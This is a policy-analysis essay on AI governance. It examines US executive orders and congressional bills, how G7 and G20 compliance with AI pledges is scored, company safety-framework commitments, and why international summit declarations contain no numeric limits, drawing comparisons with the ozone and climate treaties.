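The revocation of Biden's order left the federal government with no general compute threshold for AI developers. A June 2026 order encourages developers to give officials access to the most advanced models 30 days before release. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that the administration had scrapped a stricter version two weeks before the signing, after complaints from industry, and that the new order forbids agencies to require licences or advance approval.

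The order therefore contains a number but no obligation, and officials used other means to keep models off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that this amounted to licensing in practice. These interventions restricted companies far more than any compute threshold has, and developers had no published figure they could use to predict them. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, according to The Information.

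Members of Congress have proposed putting such powers into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
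- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** this discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI altogether, along with systems that show listed "precursor" traits.

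The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator would need a unit to measure that growth, and training compute would be a poor choice if developers can keep improving their models without using more of it. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, which would give officials some time to find a better unit.

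## What happens when vague pledges are scored

Governments also make promises about AI at the G7 and the G20, a larger group of major economies, and researchers at the University of Toronto grade how well they keep them. The university's G7 Research Group has published annual reports on members' compliance with their summit promises since 1996, according to the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020). In 2015 Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, cited the group's compliance figure of about 80% for the G7, adding that Germany, "with its 87%, comes off pretty well".

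### How a promise becomes a percentage

The researchers work in four steps:

1. They choose a small set of priority commitments. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, which describes the method, says that these must be measurable.
2. They define the important words one by one, often from a dictionary.
3. They write a rule for what counts as full, partial and no compliance.
4. They list what each member did after the summit, and give it +1, 0 or −1.

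At the Apulia summit in Italy in June 2024, G7 leaders made 465 commitments, 25 of them on AI. The group assessed 20 of the 465. In one of those, the leaders said they would work to ensure that AI fostered "inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work".

Under the coding rule, that promise is a qualitative intention. The promise has no unit of its own, so *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) scores it by counting each member's "strong" and weak actions. Funding research on the future of work counted as a strong action, and attending a meeting about it counted as a weak one. A member that took at least four strong actions by May 2025 was rated fully compliant. One to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones, scored 0. A member scored −1 if it did less, acted against the commitment, or promoted AI at work without any step towards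 inclusiveness.

The definitions were stricter than the scoring rule. The assessors defined "ensure" as "to make something certain to happen", but counted actions "toward" equal opportunities. They did not measure whether women, rural workers or immigrants had a better chance of an AI-related job in 2025 than in 2024. A small grant could also count for as much as a large one.

Seven of the eight members (the EU counts as one) scored +1, and France scored 0:

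average score = (7 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 8 = 0.875, reported as +0.88

The scale runs from −1 to +1, so the researchers convert the average to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2:

(0.875 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.9375, reported as 94%

Readers can easily mistake the score for the share of the pledge that governments kept. The G7 would have scored 50% if all eight members had complied only partly.

### Judgment calls at Apulia

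France lost its point because the analyst found many supportive statements but few strong actions, and no significant spending or legal reform. During the assessment period, the French government had hosted the Paris summit, which covered the future of work. It had also put €400,000 into an AI workshop in Toulon that was supposed to create about 30 jobs.

Canada's +1 was based on a much longer list of items, some only loosely connected to equal opportunity. It includes C$79.1 million for a telecommunications project with Ericsson and a round of grants to Ottawa companies whose products included drones for monitoring avalanches. The American list includes the $3.8 million from USAID that was part of the San Francisco research pledge, although the Trump administration was by then dismantling the agency.

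The hardest case was the United States as a whole. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI halfway through the period, and under the assessors' rule, cancelling earlier strong actions could count as acting against the commitment. The analyst decided that the deregulation did not reverse any policy on inclusiveness, and gave weight to a new order on AI education and apprenticeships. That is defensible, but a stricter analyst could have given −1, and the G7's result would have been:

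(6 × 1 + 0 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.625, or 81%

One disputed decision about one member was therefore worth more than 12 percentage points.

### Four assessments and an average of 92%

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, put the G7's average compliance with its AI commitments at 92%, compared with 78% across all subjects since the summits began. The 92% comes from only four assessments, one each from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. Without the lowest score, the average would be 98%. Kirton left out the Apulia score, which would have raised the average from 92% to 93%.

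| Summit | What leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G7, Charlevoix, 2018 | To promote reskilling programmes, including policies aimed at women and underrepresented groups | 75% |
| G7, Biarritz, 2019 | To "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" and share research | 100% |
| G7, Cornwall, 2021 | To "aim to rally all partners" around a human-centric approach to AI | 94% |
| G7, Hiroshima, 2023 | One of six AI commitments, on subjects such as standards and international discussions | 100% |
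| G20, New Delhi, 2023 | To promote cooperation and further discussions on AI governance | 95% (interim) |
| G7, Apulia, 2024 | To work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |

The Charlevoix promise, which at least named a type of programme and the people it should reach, got the lowest score, while the promise to continue exploring got the highest possible score. Six results are too few to establish a pattern, but these are what we would expect if vaguer promises were easier to keep.

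Compliance on AI looks less exceptional in a larger sample. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, written for the 2026 Evian summit, reported average compliance of 74% on 22 digital commitments covering AI, information technology and quantum computing, slightly below the G7's overall 78%. Average compliance with six commitments from the 2025 summit was 83% by that December. Across the 22, Britain scored highest with 90% and Italy lowest with 51%. These figures should be read as approximate, since the eight members' scores average 77% rather than 74%. The 22 are also a small part of the 332 commitments G7 leaders have made on these subjects.

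The G20 result in the table is for the 2023 leaders' summit in New Delhi, not the AI summit held there in 2026. Members promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave +1 to 18 of the 20 members, including China, Russia and the United States, and 0 to Argentina and Mexico. The average was 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90, which converts to 95%.

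A country would have found it difficult to fail. Under the scoring guidelines, a verbal affirmation could count as action, and promoting cooperation didn't require a new initiative. The analyst credited Argentina with strong action on cooperation for agreeing to a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that was adopted by consensus. All 19 countries in the group could claim the same credit, so even without other action, each was nearly certain to score at least 0, and the G20 about 50%.

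Even the second half of the test was open to interpretation. Argentina had held a regional conference that covered guidelines for regulating AI in South America. The analyst found no strong action on governance, but another reader might well have counted the conference.

### Did leaders keep their word or ask little of themselves?

Kirton accepts the high scores as evidence that "what G7 leaders promise together at their summits, their governments then do back home". There is some support for this reading. The Toronto researchers do mark members down, as they did France, and they use the same three-point scale for every subject, so a lenient scale alone would not explain why the AI pledges scored 14 points above the average.

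An older school of thought about treaties also supports this reading. Its members, whom Downs and two co-authors call "managerialists", had found that states generally comply with their agreements and seldom need the threat of punishment. The managerialists attributed most failures to ambiguous wording, limited capacity or economic changes outside a state's control. Because they thought few states meant to cheat, they recommended help and transparency.

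Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of those findings but rejected the conclusion drawn from them. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district without cuts, finds about the same number in both, and decides that rehearsals make no difference. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler, so the count means little unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

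States choose which promises to make, and they seldom spend time negotiating agreements they expect to break. A high compliance rate could therefore mean either that states will keep any promise or that they make only promises that are easy to keep. To separate the two, Downs and colleagues proposed looking at an agreement's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far states have to change their behaviour because of it. As a rough baseline, a researcher can use the situation when states signed, or the trend beforehand.

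In one model, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs if they had no treaty. As the treaty requires larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A cut of 5% holds if a cheater would face two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Countries can therefore comply very well with shallow agreements under hardly any enforcement, which tells us little about how well they would comply with a deep one.

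Their model fits the Apulia pledge only loosely, because no G7 country gains much by neglecting inclusiveness at work while the others promote it. The point about easy music fits very well, because the actions listed for Germany and Canada include two that would have happened without the pledge. Germany's list includes the start of the EU's AI Act in August 2024, which European lawmakers had settled before the Apulia summit. Canada's includes its AI safety institute, which it funded from a budget that also came before the summit.

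The Toronto group has scored ambition before. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, rated it separately on a five-point scale, first asking whether a commitment changed the status quo or merely maintained it. One phrase that signalled maintenance was "We will continue to", which opens the Biarritz promise on AI. An ambition score printed next to that promise's 100% would have made the 100% much less impressive.

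Downs and colleagues have the better explanation on this evidence, though nobody has tested it properly for AI. The assessors could test it by counting each member's strong actions in the year before a summit as well as the year after. If Canada took as many in the year before the Apulia summit as in the year after, its +1 is not evidence that the promise had an effect.

### Vague pledges, harsher marking

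A vague promise doesn't always get a high score. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from AI companies, and 16 companies had signed by 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the text gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. Like the Toronto group, they had to invent a unit, so they turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators.

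The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored 0%.

The scores differ mostly because the marking schemes differ. A G7 member could earn full marks with any four strong actions from an open-ended list, while a company needed public evidence on each of 30 specific points. Wang and colleagues warn that some companies may have taken security measures without publishing them, so 17% could be too low. Two teams can therefore get very different results from similarly loose promises, and the percentage depends as much on how the assessors marked as on what the governments or companies did.

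### A deadline that companies could miss

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, so assessors had a document and a date to check. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, ran a Seoul Commitment Tracker for the original 16 signatories. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the group found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. In its announcement, The Midas Project (2025) named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among the ten that had missed at least part of the promise.

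On the Toronto scale, the companies' result would be:

(6 × 1 + 4 × 0 − 6 × 1) ÷ 16 = 0, or 50%

The G7 scored 94% for inclusive work, almost twice the AI companies' score. That doesn't mean governments are almost twice as reliable, because the companies, unlike the G7 leaders, had given outsiders a simple way to tell when they had broken a pledge.

Later counts show that few of the remaining companies had since published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which the evaluation group METR updated that December, lists twelve of the 20 signatories as having published one. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, joined after Seoul, so ten of the original 16 had published. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight of the 20 without a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI.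 The other five were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM and Samsung had published related documents. IBM's summarizes its existing practices, and Samsung's is a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

METR also recorded what each framework contained, which allows a stricter count for the original 16:

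| By December 2025 | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | 10 |
| Included conditions for halting a model's deployment | 9 |
| Included thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 8 |
| Included conditions for halting a model's development | 6 |

Companies do worse when they are scored on what their documents commit them to do than on whether the documents exist. Quality is even harder to score. The Midas Project checked whether companies had frameworks and also graded them, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. It found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including those that had met the deadline. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited, partly because there are no standard external audits.

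A company can also publish a framework on time and weaken it later. The Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic. Mistral AI, which had no framework on METR's list, came last, but xAI, which had one, failed too.

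## Why the summit pledges contain so few numbers

The governments that left numbers out of their summit texts put chip targets into national strategies and compute thresholds into law, so they do not avoid figures in general. Officials, researchers and critics have offered four main explanations: rivalry, sequence, format and measurement. More than one can be true, but they lead to different expectations about a future agreement. If rivalry kept the numbers out, powerful states would probably reject a figure proposed tomorrow, but if the format of the summits did, they might accept it.

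### Rivalry: states avoid limits on themselves

A state that is competing over AI has good reason to sign a vague pledge and refuse a precise one. It can interpret a promise of responsible AI development in its own favour. A ceiling on training compute would slow it down if it complied and expose any breach, and a rival that cheated could pull ahead. States might all be safer if every one of them accepted the ceiling, but any state that accepted it alone would be worse off. After the Paris summit, Transformer called this a "collective action" problem that only meaningful international agreements could solve, and concluded that "the age of polite summit declarations and non-binding commitments must end".

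The best evidence for this explanation comes from American officials. In Paris, Vice President Vance said a new industrial revolution would never come if "overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary to advance the ball", according to VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*. He also called the United States the leader in AI and said the administration "plans to keep it that way", according to extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025).

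A year later in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026), the head of the US delegation, was blunter: "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he also advised other governments against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Those two objections cover most of what a summit could produce, because a text without numbers is likely to be symbolic and enforceable limits would take away some of each state's freedom to decide for itself.

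Other governments have also turned towards competition. Shamir and Khullar (2025) suggested in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that rapid progress in AI may explain why governments were abandoning joint safety frameworks for national plans. At the 2025 G7 summit in Canada, the leaders' statement on AI was mainly about prosperity, and its flagship initiatives were meant to speed up adoption by governments and small firms.

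However, American officials objected in their speeches to much more than measurable limits. Kratsios complained of "risk-focused obsessions" and bureaucratic control, and R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting European-style precaution. Officials with those views might oppose international rules on AI even if China had no AI industry. The speeches also can't explain the missing numbers at Bletchley and Seoul, because a different administration was in office then and had just put a compute threshold into its own rules.

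### Sequence: general texts first, numbers later

Diplomats often begin with a treaty of broad principles and add figures later in a protocol, which is a supplementary treaty. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on possible AI treaties, explains that this approach is attractive because states keep a lot of discretion over how to apply the principles and can agree on more detailed rules once the framework exists.

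Three weeks before the Paris summit, researchers including Dennis and Clifford gave similar advice. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* warned that "demanding too much too quickly risks undermining sustained participation", especially during a change of American president. They thought later summits could take up commitments that were not yet politically feasible.

The best precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs, the chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that destroy ozone, because governments couldn't agree on any. The United States, Canada and several Nordic countries wanted to ban most uses in sprays, as the United States had already done at home. The European Community preferred to cap production capacity, which its factories had not yet reached. Each side had proposed the rule that would cost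 it least. Governments asked the UN Environment Programme to continue the negotiations, aiming for a protocol in 1987.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 30 months after the convention. Its unit is the weight of each chemical multiplied by a rating of how much ozone it destroys compared with a standard CFC. Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-12 (rated 1.0) and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 (rated 0.8) in 1986. Its baseline would be:

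(100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 140 weighted tonnes

Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. The example country's ceiling would have fallen from 140 tonnes to 112 and then to 70. Governments later strengthened these cuts to a complete phase-out.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol to a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and financial and technical help that made joining attractive to developing countries. AI lacks at least the scientific consensus, and the same work adds that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

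Climate negotiations were slower and less successful. In the 1992 climate convention, industrial countries accepted only a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 then set legally binding targets for developed countries, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). Together, these countries were to cut emissions by at least 5% from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012.

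Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would bind the United States without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The United States, then the world's largest emitter, never ratified the protocol, and Canada later withdrew. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments went back to letting each country choose its own target.

For biological weapons the second step failed. The 1972 convention bans these weapons but has no system of inspections. In 1994 its members set up a group to negotiate a protocol for checking compliance, and the group worked on it for more than six years. The talks collapsed without a protocol after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the draft would not catch cheats and would put national security and companies' secrets at risk.

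By December 2026, 37 months had passed since Bletchley, longer than the ozone negotiators took to get from principles to numbers but much shorter than the 67 months between the climate convention and Kyoto. The delay alone therefore doesn't disprove the explanation that principles come first and numbers follow. A bigger problem for that explanation is that ministers at Seoul gave nobody the job of writing risk thresholds, whereas governments working on ozone, climate and biological weapons each assigned the second text to a named negotiating group.

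The Council of Europe's AI treaty at least has the right legal form, a framework convention. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the treaty contains neither of the bright lines the researchers used to identify rules on risks from general-purpose AI. Eight of the jurisdictions studied had negotiated or signed the treaty, and none of them took on a duty aimed at general-purpose AI models by doing so.

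### Format: nobody had the job of proposing a number

On this view, nobody proposed a number at the summits, so governments never had to refuse one. The most detailed account of how the summits work is *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford University memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025). Its 30 authors include Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit and was one of Britain's chief negotiators for Seoul.

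Governments have chosen each host ad hoc, and the host sets the agenda and guest list. No permanent secretariat keeps records or follows up on earlier promises, so a plan made at one summit can easily have no one responsible for it at the next. Velasco and colleagues warned that meetings every six months, without enough preparation and staff, could become "repetitive, substanceless or with limited progress on implementing prior commitments". Dennis and colleagues noted that the host of the summit after Paris was still unannounced three weeks before Paris opened.

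Accounts from people who attended the later summits fit this explanation. The RUSI commentary said that AI safety researchers had come to Paris wrongly expecting the organizers to respect the process begun at Bletchley. France was free to change direction because no agreement between hosts required it to continue the earlier work. India opened its summit to 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by participants, described it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

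India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters there was "huge consensus" on the declaration and that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of endorsers, which he hoped would pass 80, Common Dreams reported. A host with that aim has no reason to add a figure that might discourage a country from signing.

Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. A core group of perhaps 16 members, including the United States, China and the EU, would negotiate on the most advanced AI, while a larger group discussed AI's benefits. Past, present and future hosts would plan together, and a small permanent team would provide continuity. They tentatively suggested a country's computing operations as one criterion for membership, but this number would have been used only to decide who could attend, not to set members' obligations.

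The summit format does not fully explain the lack of numbers. India had a year to prepare, about twice as long as South Korea, and produced a text with less substance, so lack of time can't be the main cause. Small groups have not reliably done better either. For example, the nine governments behind the November 2026 declaration on AI safety set no date.

Governments also chose this format. They could have funded a secretariat, and Velasco and colleagues accept that the main challenge is sustaining political will, not institutional design. They also consider the loose format a strength, because it let heads of government get involved and secure commitments quickly. The companies' deadline for publishing safety frameworks came out of the same improvised series of summits.

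### Measurement: there is no accepted unit of safety

Governments can limit emissions in tonnes because the gas they measure is also the gas that does the damage. AI safety has no equivalent measure, because training compute is only a rough guide to danger and a model's test results depend partly on how evaluators run the test.

The tests also go out of date. According to Brookings, discussions in New Delhi showed that new capabilities are hard to test when models already get near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks. It is easier to check whether a model is reliable at things it is known to do. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* reports that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which is where governments most need scientific agreement. A government that pledged to keep those risks below a certain level would have no agreed way to show that it had succeeded.

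Governments have acted on imperfect measures before. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol stated in the text that its ozone-depletion ratings were estimates, and provided for revising them. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that the development and release of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For example, an auditor could check whether a company had run a required test before release without deciding how safe the model was.

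The difficulty of measuring risk may explain why governments set no joint risk threshold, but it can't explain why a whole declaration contains no figures. The Paris statement set no targets even for jobs or electricity use, which are easier to measure. Governments could also have promised a sum of money or a number of published evaluations.

### The explanations against three cases

Each explanation predicts what should have happened to the Seoul threshold plan, compute thresholds in domestic law, and American support for the Paris and New Delhi texts.

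| Explanation | Seoul threshold plan | Domestic compute thresholds | US endorsed New Delhi but not Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | A leading AI power blocks it. **Unclear:** it lapsed, with no recorded refusal | Governments create duties but don't cap their own developers. **Holds** | The US treats both texts alike, since neither limits it. **Fails** |
| Sequence | A later text supplies the figures. **Fails so far** | National figures come early and move closer together. **Partly holds** | Texts become firmer while early members stay. **Fails** |
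| Format | It lapses when the host changes. **Holds** | Figures appear where officials have the job of writing them. **Holds** | The host weakens the text until reluctant states can sign. **Partly holds** |
| Measurement | There is no threshold until the tests improve. **Holds** | Governments avoid figures, or use a rough substitute. **Only the weaker version holds** | No prediction |

The threshold plan is the least useful of the three cases, because rivalry, format and measurement would all lead us to expect it to lapse. The plan had no secretariat and lapsed, while the scientific report due by the same summit had one and appeared on time. This is only weak evidence for format, because the report placed no limit on any country, so even fierce rivals could let it go ahead.

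Domestic law is the strongest evidence against the measurement explanation. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento faced the same scientific uncertainty as the ministers at Seoul, yet they chose a rough number and arranged to review it. The rivalry explanation fits the laws fairly well, because none of them caps compute. The EU, which has few of the leading developers, set the lowest threshold and attached the heaviest duties to it, while Washington repealed its own threshold. California fits less well, since it adopted a threshold even though several of the most affected companies are based there. But its duties are light, and a state government is not competing with China in the way Washington is.

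The sequence explanation, that national rules can come first, also has some support here. The United States restricted CFCs in sprays years before there was an ozone treaty. Four of the five AI rules already use the same figure, which could become the basis of a common standard, although the EU's figure is lower.

The American decision on the two declarations is a poor test of any explanation for the lack of numbers, because neither text had any. According to RUSI, The Times reported that Washington had insisted that the Paris statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the UN. CSIS mentioned reported objections to multilateralism and to wording about inclusivity and diversity. All of these objections were to topics, some of which stayed in the final text.

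Brookings suggested that the American endorsement in New Delhi might reveal some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement was also non-binding. The omission of the UN panel and dialogue may have mattered more. The endorsement was still in doubt shortly before the declaration came out, when Common Dreams reported that the United States would apparently not endorse it.

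The summit format explains the three cases best, but it is also the easiest explanation to satisfy, because it predicts no number whenever nobody has the job of writing one, and that has been the situation at every summit. It doesn't explain how the US or Chinese government would respond if someone did propose a limit, which is what the rivalry explanation addresses. Most plausibly, the format meant that governments were rarely asked for a number, and rivalry gave the most powerful of them little reason to change the format.

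### Proposals that do have a unit

Researchers have already drafted agreements with a measurable limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers sample treaty language for major governments, with a commentary. It leaves some details for later talks, following the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which each country negotiates its own inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

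Proposals of this kind use training compute as their unit and limit how much anyone may use to train an AI model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from such a limit and examines when governments should raise it. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed and that none of them can remotely switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation.

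Finke judges possible conditions for raising the limit by four standards:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition reflects the real level of danger.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that it has been met.
- **Sovereignty:** whether states keep enough control over their own decisions.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

More accurate criteria tend to be harder to verify. Everyone can tell when a fixed period has ended, but AI may not have become safer by then, and developers could spend the time preparing to restart. A council of experts could assess the danger itself, but governments might disagree with its judgment or weigh the risks differently. Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second, assuming that governments willing to sign at all would take the danger about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s.

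Finke recommends a compromise. The limit would stay in place for a fixed period, and a new organization, founded at the start, would then specify the conditions for relaxing it. A state could leave early in extraordinary circumstances, and Finke suggests four months' notice because the fastest data centre took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, the members would have roughly enough time to respond. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that earlier researchers had studied.

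Finke's proposal narrows the measurement problem. Governments could state a compute limit, an expiry date and a notice period today, but they lack a reliable way to tell when lifting the limit would be safe, which Finke calls an open problem. The limit would probably also have to fall over time, because algorithms and training data keep improving.

A number is also only one part of an AI treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, discusses five processes that those proposals depend on: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verifying compliance and giving states incentives to comply. The summits have made the most progress on building scientific consensus.

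No government appears to have formally proposed a joint compute limit of this kind. The closest to an official answer came in September 2026, after an AI industry executive proposed slowing the development of frontier models. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that America must stay ahead of China. At a summit in New Delhi that weekend, Xi Jinping promoted a China-led open-source AI network for developing economies. The executive conceded that a verifiable limit covering both countries might not be achievable.

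This is the clearest refusal on record, and Trump's reason was rivalry. But the proposal came from industry, not from another government. Refusing to slow down is also different from refusing a limit that applies equally to China and that American inspectors can check, and Trump's answer doesn't settle whether he would accept such a limit. The US Senate made a similar distinction in its vote before Kyoto, when senators objected to a treaty that would bind their country but not its competitors.

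### What a recorded offer would settle

The US and China have been willing to make other promises to each other, including deliverables. In the same month as Trump's refusal, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview afterwards (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The pledge covers far more decisions than the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is looser, since an officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by software is arguably "involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)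 reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

Both promises leave each country free to build the most powerful AI it can. Governments have also asked for duties that would fall mainly on companies, such as the mandatory testing that 21 national leaders called for in September, as Stanciuc reported. This suggests that the next agreements are more likely to contain communication channels, reports, testing requirements and bans on particular uses than limits on what a state may develop.

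What governments have volunteered is not good evidence for much more than that. The summit declarations may be a poor guide to what governments will do about AI, as first texts were in two earlier cases. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs, yet states agreed to limit them within three years. Governments began work on inspections for biological weapons in 1994, but the effort failed.

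A government could learn more by making two offers. The first would be a number that is easy to meet, such as a promise that each signatory with a testing institute will publish five model evaluations before the next summit. Rivalry and the difficulty of measurement would give states little reason to refuse, because the promise counts publications and doesn't restrict development. If a host proposed it and most governments accepted, that would be strong evidence that the format had been the main obstacle. If the leading AI powers refused even this, they would have to be objecting to much more than limits on their own capabilities.

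The second offer would be a ceiling on training compute that applied equally to the United States and China, with inspections in both. The reasons for a refusal would then matter as much as the refusal:

- If a government accepted that the inspections would work but still wanted to stay ahead, that would support the rivalry explanation.
- If it objected that compute was the wrong thing to count, and later accepted a better measure, that would support measurement.
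- If it asked for more time and agreed to a negotiating group with a deadline, as governments did after the Vienna Convention, that would support sequence.

Britain's change of position between Paris and New Delhi suggests that a government's stated reason may not be its real one. Later behaviour is therefore better evidence of governments' reasons than their explanations are, and an offer that stays open for several years would reveal more than one limited to a single summit.

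Before the ozone negotiators signed anything, everyone knew which countries wanted to ban sprays, which wanted to cap production capacity, and what each side stood to lose. There is no comparable record of offers and refusals from the AI summits. A government that proposed a figure at Geneva in June 2027 would start one, even if every other country rejected it.
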